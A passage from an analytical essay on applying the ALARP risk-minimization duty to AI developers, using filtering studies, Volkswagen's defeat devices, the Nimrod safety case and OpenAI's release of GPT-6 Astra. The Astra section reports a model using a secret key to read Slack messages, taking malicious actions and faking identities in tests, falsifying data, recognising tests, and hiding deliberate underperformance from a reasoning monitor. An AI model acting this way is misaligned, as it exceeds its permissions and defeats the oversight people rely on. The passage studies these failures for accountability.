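O'Brien and colleagues also tested the measures alone and in combination. A filtered model could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt. Circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented this, but by itself it stopped working after retraining on harmless text. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but even the combination failed when testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

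They also tested training a model on deliberately false documents about biological threats, expecting this to strengthen the protection. It gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. This result belongs in a record of options because a failed test is about the best reason a developer can give for rejecting a measure.

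Whether to filter more strictly was also a close decision. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from EleutherAI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers work, reports that using the stricter filter throughout training removed slightly more threat-related knowledge but slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test. The team judged the weaker filter more effective overall. A developer under ALARP would also have to estimate what those few points of general knowledge are worth to users.

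Other studies support filtering, though the size of the effect varies. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons information from the training data for Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a baseline of random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, and it worked better on larger models than on smaller ones. That trend is encouraging, but the leading commercial models are far larger than any model in these experiments whose size is public.

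The cost of filtering depends on when the developer considers it. Before training, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter adds less than 1 percent to the computing bill. After training, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch, which costs more than 100 times as much as the filter. Filtering may then be too expensive only because the developer considered it too late. A reviewer might accept that reason for the current model but shouldn't accept it for the next one.

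Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of existing safety cases for advanced AI, which mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that aerospace systems are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes don't crash when tested. They want developers to eliminate hazards first, reduce those that remain, and document every action they take on the residual risk.

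They may rule out elimination too soon in their example. They say a developer cannot completely remove knowledge of dangerous weapons because the training data is so large, then move on to training the model's behaviour and adding guardrails. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a developer can remove much of that knowledge cheaply, at least in a fairly small model. The record should therefore include partial removal, with its measured effect and its cost.

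### Pricing a model that inspects welds

Most published attempts to apply ALARP to machine learning discuss the principle without working through a case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the evidence a developer would need but give no example with monetary figures. Dong and colleagues list ALARP beside other tests, such as whether a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces, and report that there is no commonly acknowledged practice for certifying systems that learn. A system can be safer than the one it replaces and still lack a cheap safeguard, so passing that test does not prove that its risk has been minimized.

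In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, calculate an example. They trained a model to find defects in X-ray images of welds, tested it on 246 images, and compared the costs of three arrangements: an inspector examines every image, the model works alone, or the inspector examines only the images in which the model reported one of the two more serious defects. The costs include inspection, repairs and the expected cost of failures from missed defects.

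| Condition of the weld | Inspector examines everything | Model alone | Inspector examines serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Incompletely joined | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Sharing the work costs least when a weld is sound, and full inspection costs least when it has any of the three defects. If the defects are equally common, sharing costs less overall than full inspection when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound.

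The calculation is clear and easy to check, but it drops a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit, even if the cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose 90 percent of the welds are sound. Sharing the work costs about £391 per image and full inspection £500, so the method selects sharing. But about £175 of the £391 is the expected cost of failures that the model would let through. Full inspection would avert that £175 of harm for about £285 of extra spending, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.6. If the harm falls on people, an employer using a disproportion factor of 3 would have to keep inspecting everything, and could switch to sharing only if at least about 94 percent of the welds were sound.

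The example also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but chose it because it makes the comparison hardest for the model. The model would look better against tired or inconsistent inspectors.

Their most useful contribution for AI developers may be a way to decide how much testing is enough. More testing has value only if the result could change a decision. For incompletely joined welds, the three arrangements have fairly similar costs, so knowing more about the model's reliability could change the choice. They estimate that this knowledge is worth up to £5,107 per 100 images. For sound welds it is worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the preferred arrangement. In the three-option example, the developer likewise needs no precise estimate for A, because it must adopt A whether the failure rate falls to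 100 or 150 per million. The money is better spent on measuring B, where telling a rate of 40 per million from one of 30 would take millions of trials.

Di Francesco and colleagues end with five steps for auditors, who should:

- identify the decisions that depend on the model
- review how the duty holder looks for risks and measures them
- check that the amount of testing suits the possible consequences
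- check who is responsible for oversight
- obtain documents showing that the remaining risk is tolerable and that further reduction would be disproportionate

The weld example only partly carries out the last step. It identifies the best of three arrangements but leaves out other options, such as a second model or sharper images, so it does not show that every reasonable measure was compared.

### Harms without a price and measures nobody has tried

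The method needs a value for the harm. A developer can estimate the value for an invented citation from wasted hours and court penalties, but Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite".

Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but it can't if the harm really is infinite. Any safeguard that lowered the probability of that harm at all would then be justified however much it cost, and the developer could never release the model.

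Putting a very large finite value on a catastrophe gives an answer, but nobody can check it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm and a safeguard costs $5 million a year. At a factor of 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 2 million. No test can measure such a small change. The calculation is still useful because it shows how strong a claim the developer is making when it refuses. For harms like these, the main protection has to be a fixed limit on the risk or a decision to withhold the model.

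The record also cannot include a measure that nobody has thought of. In 2024, a careful developer could have listed every known filter and still omitted the combination of probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, and it would be unfair to call that omission a breach.

Untested measures are harder to judge, since a developer could refuse them all for lack of evidence. It can treat the test as a measure with its own cost and benefit. In the three-option example, $2 million of yearly harm remains after A. If a $100,000 experiment has a one in five chance of finding a way to halve that harm, its expected benefit is about $200,000 in the first year, before subtracting the cost of implementing the result. A developer would struggle to justify refusing it. However, the one in five is a guess, and researchers' expectations can be badly wrong. O'Brien and colleagues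 had good reason to try false documents, because Anthropic had already reported a successful small-scale trial.

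## How developers can appear to minimize a risk without doing so

A record of options is only as good as the measurements, prices and reasons the developer enters in it. A developer can fill in every column and leave the failure about as likely as before. It may do this deliberately, by mistake, or because everyone involved was under pressure to reach the same answer, and the record can look much the same in each case.

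### Improving the score and not the behaviour

The crudest method is to build a product that behaves well only during a test. Volkswagen's engineers did this with diesel cars, as the company admitted in its January 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice.

In 2006 a Volkswagen team was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. The supervisors realised that they could not build one that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on rollers using published driving patterns, so the engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road the car used another mode, in which it sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

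Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it as it was. That November, staff took their objections to a senior supervisor, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two more supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then refined the cheating software so that cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

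Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, and for more than a year its staff gave California's regulator false explanations for them, such as driving patterns. In August 2015 an employee departed from an approved script and told the regulator that some cars controlled their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted using the device two weeks later, by which time about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States contained such software. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents as the admission approached. In April 2017 a court accepted the company's guilty plea and ordered it to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *US v. Volkswagen*.

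A reviewer should look for a gap between the developer's test results and measurements that others have taken in ordinary use. American law required carmakers to describe and justify every device that changed the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. A regulator could ask AI developers for a similar list of filters and settings that work differently during tests. The list would not cover evaluation awareness, since a model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it.

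### Safety benchmarks that mislead

Even when a developer hasn't manipulated a safety score, a rise in it may also not show that the developer has done anything about the risk. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used general tests to give each of dozens of models a capability score, then checked how closely the models' safety scores correlated with it. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on such a test just by training a more capable model, and present the increase as the result of safety work.

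Lawyers are better off if a more capable model invents fewer cases, whatever the reason, but a score that rises with general ability is poor evidence of what the developer did about the risk. It also gives a reviewer little information about risks that grow with ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. To check whether the safeguard helped, the reviewer can compare the new model with others of similar general ability, or ask for the new model's score with the safeguard switched off.

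Selective reporting is harder to see, because each published number may be accurate. The best-documented AI example comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on their answers, not by safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best results. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. In April 2025 Meta also publicised a high ranking for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one people could download. Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

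A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result can appear to have reduced a risk through luck alone. Suppose it tests 27 versions, each on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 10 percent. The lowest measured rate will be about 8 percent on average, so the developer will appear to have removed a fifth of the failures. A reviewer should ask how many versions and tests there were, and should ask for a new test of the version customers will use.

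Developers also change their tests between models, often for good reason. In 2025 OpenAI began to report a harder set of safety tests, which it calls Production Benchmarks, because its models had come close to the maximum score on the old set. It also published earlier models' scores on the new tests, so readers could compare the models on the same tests. A table can mislead if it compares a new model's score on a new test with an old model's score on an old test. If the developer still has both models, it can run both on both tests.

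### Narrowing the definition of the failure

Suppose the legal research model produces 80 bad citations in 10,000 answers. In 30, the case does not exist, and in the other 50, the case is real but the quotation is invented. If the developer counts only non-existent cases as invented citations, its measured failure rate falls by more than 60 percent, but lawyers receive as many false quotations as before.

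Volkswagen tried something similar in a public statement. In November 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused it of using cheating software in its larger, 3-litre engines too. The company replied the same day that it had installed no software in them "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". This denial did not cover software that altered emissions in a manner the company regarded as permitted. Seventeen days later, representatives of its subsidiary Audi admitted that the engines contained at least three undisclosed devices and, under questioning, that one of them met the legal definition of a defeat device.

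A reviewer should question qualifying words of this kind and any definition that changed between two reports. The reviewer can ask for the count under the old definition and for a sample of the outputs that graders noticed but did not count.

### Choosing a weak comparison

A developer can make a safeguard look more effective by comparing the result with something worse than the realistic alternative. For example, a new model might fail 100 times per million uses, which is 75 percent less than the 400 failures it would have without any safeguards. But if the model customers already have fails 110 times per million uses, the new one fails only 9 percent less often.

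The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an improvement appears. For example, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers system is 87 percent below the figure from 2025, but only 32 percent below the rate Cunningham and colleagues found when they retested the old design. They published all the numbers, so they did not conceal the difference.

HSE tells its inspectors of major hazards that duty holders should evaluate every option and combination of options against the same baseline. A baseline that changes from one row of the record to the next is therefore a warning sign.

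A numerical target can also be a weak point of comparison. In its guidance for inspectors on safety cases, ONR lists as a common mistake the claim that a design is ALARP because it meets the design targets.

### Overstating cost or understating harm

The developer's estimate of harm can determine the result before anyone evaluates a safeguard. In the three-option example, each failure caused $2,000 of harm. The table shows what happens if the developer enters $500 instead and changes nothing else.

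| Safeguard added | Extra yearly cost | Harm averted at $2,000 per failure | Cost divided by harm averted | Harm averted at $500 per failure | Cost divided by harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $6 million | 0.17 | $1.5 million | 0.67 |
| B | $4 million | $1.2 million | 3.3 | $0.3 million | 13 |
| C | $5 million | $0.2 million | 25 | $0.05 million | 100 |

A developer subject to a disproportion factor of 10 had to adopt B when each failure was valued at $2,000. If the developer values each failure at $500 instead, B costs about 13 times what it saves, so the developer may refuse it, even though B would still prevent 600 failures a year. The developer could reach $500 without lying, for example by counting the hour a lawyer wastes looking for the case but leaving out the court's penalty and the client's losses.

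A reviewer who cannot tell which value is right can calculate the value at which the verdict changes. At a factor of 10, the developer has to adopt B if each failure causes more than about $667 of harm. To reject B, the developer then has to defend the claim that the true figure is below $667, which is much easier to dispute than a general impression that $500 seems fair.

Duty holders can understate the probability instead. ONR reports seeing unrealistically low frequencies for unlikely events, and complex risk analyses that companies used to justify "doing nothing". Such an analysis may look impressive but rest on little reliable data, and decision-makers won't know this if the summary leaves it out. Reviewers should ask where a probability came from if the developer states no source for it, or if it is far lower than the developer's testing could support.

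A developer can inflate the cost of a safeguard by pricing an unnecessarily elaborate version. HSE accepts only the cost of a solution that is fit for purpose. Even a small exaggeration can change whether the developer has to adopt the safeguard. If a plain version of B would cost $3.5 million instead of $4 million, the ratio of cost to benefit drops from 3.3 to 2.9, and the developer has to adopt it if the threshold is a factor of 3.

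But a developer can overestimate the cost of a safeguard in good faith. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, looked back at several workplace safety standards and found that industries had often complied for much less than forecast. Complying with the cotton dust standard cost less partly because mills were buying modern machinery that was both cleaner and more productive. People who estimate the cost of a safeguard tend to assume it will use today's methods, so a reviewer should ask the developer for both the predicted and actual costs of its earlier safeguards.

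### Splitting one risk into small parts

Safeguard A costs $1 million a year and averts $6 million of harm, so the developer can't refuse it under any sensible factor. But suppose the developer assesses invented citations separately in 20 areas of law and counts A's full cost each time. If the harm is spread evenly, A averts only $300,000 in each area, so it appears to cost 3.3 times its benefit. At a factor of 3, the developer can refuse A in all 20 assessments. With 100 areas, it could refuse A even at a factor of 10.

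The mistake is to compare the whole cost with each part of the benefit separately, when it should be compared with the total benefit. Presenting B and C as a package was the opposite mistake, because combining the better safeguard with a poor one made the better one look too expensive.

Employers can also make a risk look smaller by sharing a dangerous task among several workers, which Gadd, Keeley and Balmforth (2003) call "salami slicing" in *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a report for HSE. If a task carries a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for one person, twenty people who share it equally each face a risk of 1 in 2 million. That risk is within HSE's broadly acceptable band, but the expected number of deaths is the same.

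Assessing hazards separately can also hide how they combine. ONR gives the example of assessing an earthquake and a tsunami separately when one may cause the other. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami it set off then flooded most of the backup generators. An earthquake assessment that assumed the generators would work and a tsunami assessment that assumed outside power would remain could both have looked reassuring. ONR has also found safety cases that did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many modifications. An AI developer that approves each new tool for an agent separately could make the same mistake, since permission to read email and permission to send money are more dangerous together than either is alone.

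### Reverse ALARP

Duty holders normally use the ALARP calculation to decide whether to add a safeguard. Using it to justify removing one is called reverse ALARP, which Gadd and colleagues list as a pitfall.

Suppose the developer already has B. It could have refused B at a factor of 3, so it argues that it may now switch B off, saving $4 million a year and adding $1.2 million of harm. British inspectors of major hazards would be reluctant to agree. HSE tells them that relaxing a control will be "exceptional", and gives as examples new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. HSE also expects controls to meet authoritative good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate for a particular site, so a company cannot use a favourable calculation to justify doing less.

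A fair objection to this is that two developers with identical models would have different obligations merely because one had once installed B, and a company that foresees this may decide never to try B. HSE partly answers the objection by allowing a company that has gone beyond the accepted standard to return to it.

The calculation should include only costs that the developer can still avoid, which can justify the resistance to removing B. If $3 million of B's $4 million yearly cost repays what the developer spent building it, switching B off saves only $1 million. That is less than the $1.2 million of harm B averts, so the developer has to keep it.

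A safeguard against a rare event nearly always looks like a waste of money until it is needed. Months before a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the stored chemical cool. They did this to cut costs, not on the basis of a formal ALARP argument.

When a developer removes a safeguard, a reviewer should ask what has changed since the developer adopted it. A cheaper replacement that protects users equally well could justify the removal, as could evidence that the hazard no longer exists. A new cost-benefit calculation is not enough if nothing else has changed. Reviewers should ask the same question when an AI company relies on a marginal-risk clause, because these clauses let a developer relax a safeguard after a rival releases a model without one.

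### Leaving effective measures off the list

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the broader causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

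The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find and deal with this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

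The finished safety case presented the Nimrod as safe. Haddon-Cave writes in the executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. He also writes that at meetings in 2004 the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open.

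The Ministry's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", though Haddon-Cave thought it plainly wasn't. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. Three organisations had therefore handled the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and each could assume that another had examined it properly.

Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in that bay, even though fuel and high temperatures were close together there. Fire suppression was an obvious further measure, and fitting it might or might not have been reasonably practicable. Because the safety case did not consider it, nobody had to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

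The people most likely to raise it were the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base. None of them helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. A reviewer can therefore ask who contributed to the list of options. For an AI model, the contributors should include staff who handle users' complaints and outsiders who have tried to break the safeguards. Another sign is a hazard marked "open", with no date and nobody responsible for closing it. ONR has seen companies do the same in nuclear safety cases, putting off problems to a plan of future work with uncertain deadlines.

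### Writing the argument after the decision

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document this belief. But there had been warnings, including the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

Haddon-Cave found the same habits in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". Consultants padded documents to justify their invoices. Minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether staff had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. He recommended making the documents shorter, having the armed services write them with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "Risk Cases", because the name "safety case" encouraged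 authors to start from the conclusion that the system was safe.

In the review, Haddon-Cave also thought the coroner had misread ALARP when he recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete. The word "reasonably" allows some flexibility over time as well as money, so an operator may keep using equipment with a tolerable risk while it installs an improvement at a sensible pace. That flexibility is necessary, but it also gives a careless duty holder an excuse for leaving hazards open. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave endorsed the view that the real point of ALARP is to give the most significant risks priority, but the Nimrod's safety case had done the opposite.

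A record of options can still be useful, and Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But given these problems, a reviewer should give no credit for length, and should expect the first page to describe the worst hazard and the safeguards the developer rejected for it.

ONR has found that some companies "tagged on" ALARP arguments after making their decisions. It has also noticed that the expert judgment companies rely on usually supports the conclusion that no more work or investment is needed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who study safety cases at the University of York, reject the criticism that companies only ever produce them at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. A person whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

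The simplest check is to compare dates. If a developer announced the release in March and the analysis of alternatives is from April, the analysis did not inform the decision. Another good check is whether any analysis has ever changed a decision. Suppose ten analyses were so close that each could equally have gone either way, and all ten favoured what the managers already wanted. Independent, unbiased judgments would produce that result about once in a thousand times.

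### Deceit, error and pressure

Ten convenient answers are evidence of bias, but they don't show that anybody lied. Volkswagen's intent is not in doubt, since it pleaded guilty and admitted that supervisors had approved the software, concealed it and told staff to destroy evidence. The Nimrod case is mixed. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems had deliberately kept its customer in the dark about the open hazards, though his review was not a court and had no statutory powers. He attributed much of the rest to incompetence and complacency, and rejected the coroner's remark that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

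He also described pressure that no single person had chosen. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years while being repeatedly reorganised. According to *The Nimrod Review*, priorities shifted towards financial targets at the expense of safety. A junior manager with too little time and a contractor who wanted to be paid could produce a misleading safety case without anyone ordering one.

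Regulation can add to the pressure to appear safe. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that duty holders increasingly take ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to mean as low as the regulator will permit, and that demonstrating safety is starting to diverge from achieving it. A company in that position may do more than the law requires and still spend the money on whatever is easiest to show an inspector.

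The remedy depends on whether the cause is deceit, an honest mistake or pressure. Punishment may deter deceit, but it does little about honest mistakes, which an independent check is more likely to catch. Pressure is the hardest to deal with because it remains even if the people are replaced. It helps if whoever judges the safeguards does not answer to whoever promised the release date. But the cause is often irrelevant to whether a developer has met its duty. For example, a British employer that cannot show it did everything reasonably practicable has broken the law whether it lied, miscalculated or rushed.

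### Are fixed limits any safer?

A fixed numerical limit does not rule out cheating, although it leaves no list of options to trim and no value of harm to adjust. Volkswagen was subject to a fixed limit and cheated on a larger scale than anyone else in this account.

When a company may sell its product only if it meets a single numerical limit, it has a strong reason to control the test, the definition of a failure and the version it submits. It also has no lawful way to argue that the drawbacks of meeting the limit should count. Audi's engineers wanted their 3-litre cars to use less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, because a bigger tank would have taken space from the boot. Under the limit, they could only comply, withdraw the car or hide what they were doing. A duty to minimize would have let them argue openly for using less fluid, and a regulator could have rejected the argument.

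Developers can manipulate a duty to minimize in more ways. Besides the measurements it depends on, they can distort the options, the costs, the harm and the comparison. They can do much of this through a series of convenient judgments, without making a false statement.

Outsiders can prove a breach of a fixed limit more easily than a breach of a duty to minimize risk. The West Virginia researchers needed three vehicles and some instruments, and they did not need to know Volkswagen's reasons. Haddon-Cave had to reconstruct years of meetings and internal reports to establish what had gone wrong with the Nimrod's safety case, and he began only after 14 people had died.

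If the law firm's contract for the legal research model sets a limit of one invented case in 10,000 answers, the firm's best protection is the right to check a random sample of the answers it receives without telling the developer which ones. If the contract instead requires the developer to take every reasonable measure, the firm needs to see the record of options, including the rejected ones, before the developer decides to release the model.

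## When a duty to minimize has no force, and what gives it force

A duty to minimize can fail to constrain anyone even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the law firm's contract required the developer to "sufficiently minimize" invented citations, but let the developer decide when it had done so and gave the firm no right to see the tests or claim compensation. The clause would not make the developer do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

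Five gaps can leave a duty without force:

- it sets no ceiling on the risk
- the field has no agreed good practice
- the duty holder judges its own compliance
- outsiders cannot see the evidence
- a breach carries no penalty

A duty to minimize rarely loses its force because of one gap alone. The wording of the British workplace duty also sets no ceiling, but HSE can point to recognised good practice, inspect the site and prosecute, and the employer then has to prove its defence. The problem arises when several gaps occur together, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

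### The evidence for releasing Astra

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release Astra only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and stated that the safeguards met this requirement. OpenAI released the model two days later.

A model at this level can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one trial, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 41 hours of work, Astra had an attack that ran its own code on the official release.

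OpenAI considered two ways such a model could cause severe harm. It might help a malicious user, or it might attack something without permission. On the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. The test also left out the filters and monitors that protect the released model, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would get past all the safeguards. Four private firms tested the safeguards too, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

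To test for unauthorized attacks, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to touch. Sol attacked the planted target in 55 percent of runs and Astra in none.

The system card also gives counts that the launch-day overview left out, from OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks. In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 1,000 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

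Whatever the weaknesses of its standard, OpenAI took it seriously enough to accept some disruption. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

### What the outside testers found

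AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. This all happened in a simulation, so nobody was harmed.

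When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. A clearer instruction takes almost no effort and prevented about 97 percent of the attacks in this test, so a duty to minimize should require measures like it. But customers write many of Astra's instructions, and they may not think to forbid an attack they did not foresee.

Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act against real targets. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits in real incidents. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety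 research.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

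AISI's worrying result may therefore exaggerate the danger, and Apollo's reassuring result may understate it. Treating either as a pass or fail would require a rule for interpreting results when the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and OpenAI's framework doesn't include one.

### Harder to monitor

OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and chain of thought, and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The monitor runs alongside the model without checking each step first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor also depends partly on what the model includes in its chain of thought.

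Astra can control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. Astra also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that without any, Astra could solve maths problems with a time horizon of 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol.

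In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of those Sol deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI also uses capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hid an ability could be released with weaker safeguards than it should have.

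Nobody found Astra hiding its abilities without being told to, and a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack on the planted target. OpenAI said it was confident enough to release Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests showed the model was more likely to respect restrictions. That argument is only partly convincing. The result with the planted target is based on what Astra did, so it holds even if the model's reasoning is no longer readable. The fall in flags on the replayed coding tasks is weaker evidence, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there from the chain of thought.

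OpenAI's staff put the evidence into an internal Safeguards Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

### Five gaps in one decision

You can test whether a standard has a ceiling by asking what result would have failed it. AISI saw attacks in 60 of the 499 runs, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't determine whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if AISI had seen them in 200. OpenAI also promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

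Agreed good practice could make up for a missing number, as it does in an ordinary British workshop, but AI developers have little to refer to. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes how progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) maps five practices already in use: filtering training data, later training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. A survey like this is a reasonable start, but to become a standard it would also have to specify how well each safeguard must work.

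OpenAI also wrote the standard it applied and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The revision was needed because the April 2025 version had no detailed plan for Critical models. But when a company revises a rule while a product is waiting for approval under it, even its own staff may struggle to tell whether the new rule is better or only easier to meet.

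Outsiders saw only part of the evidence. The Safeguards Report stays internal because some of its contents could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold those parts from the public but not from a vetted reviewer. The public summary includes many test results but no estimate of the remaining risk and no list of the safeguards that OpenAI considered and rejected. The outside testers were also short of time and access. AISI could not complete tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's.

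The last gap concerns the penalty for breaking a promise. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". California's act requires OpenAI to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be much harder to enforce. If OpenAI had released Astra in breach of such a promise, the main consequence might have been bad publicity.

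None of this shows that releasing Astra was wrong. The evidence that it behaves better than Sol is fairly good, and a strict regulator might also have allowed the release. But an outsider can't distinguish a release that met the standard from one that OpenAI's leaders simply thought was worth the risk.

### The model that OpenAI shelved
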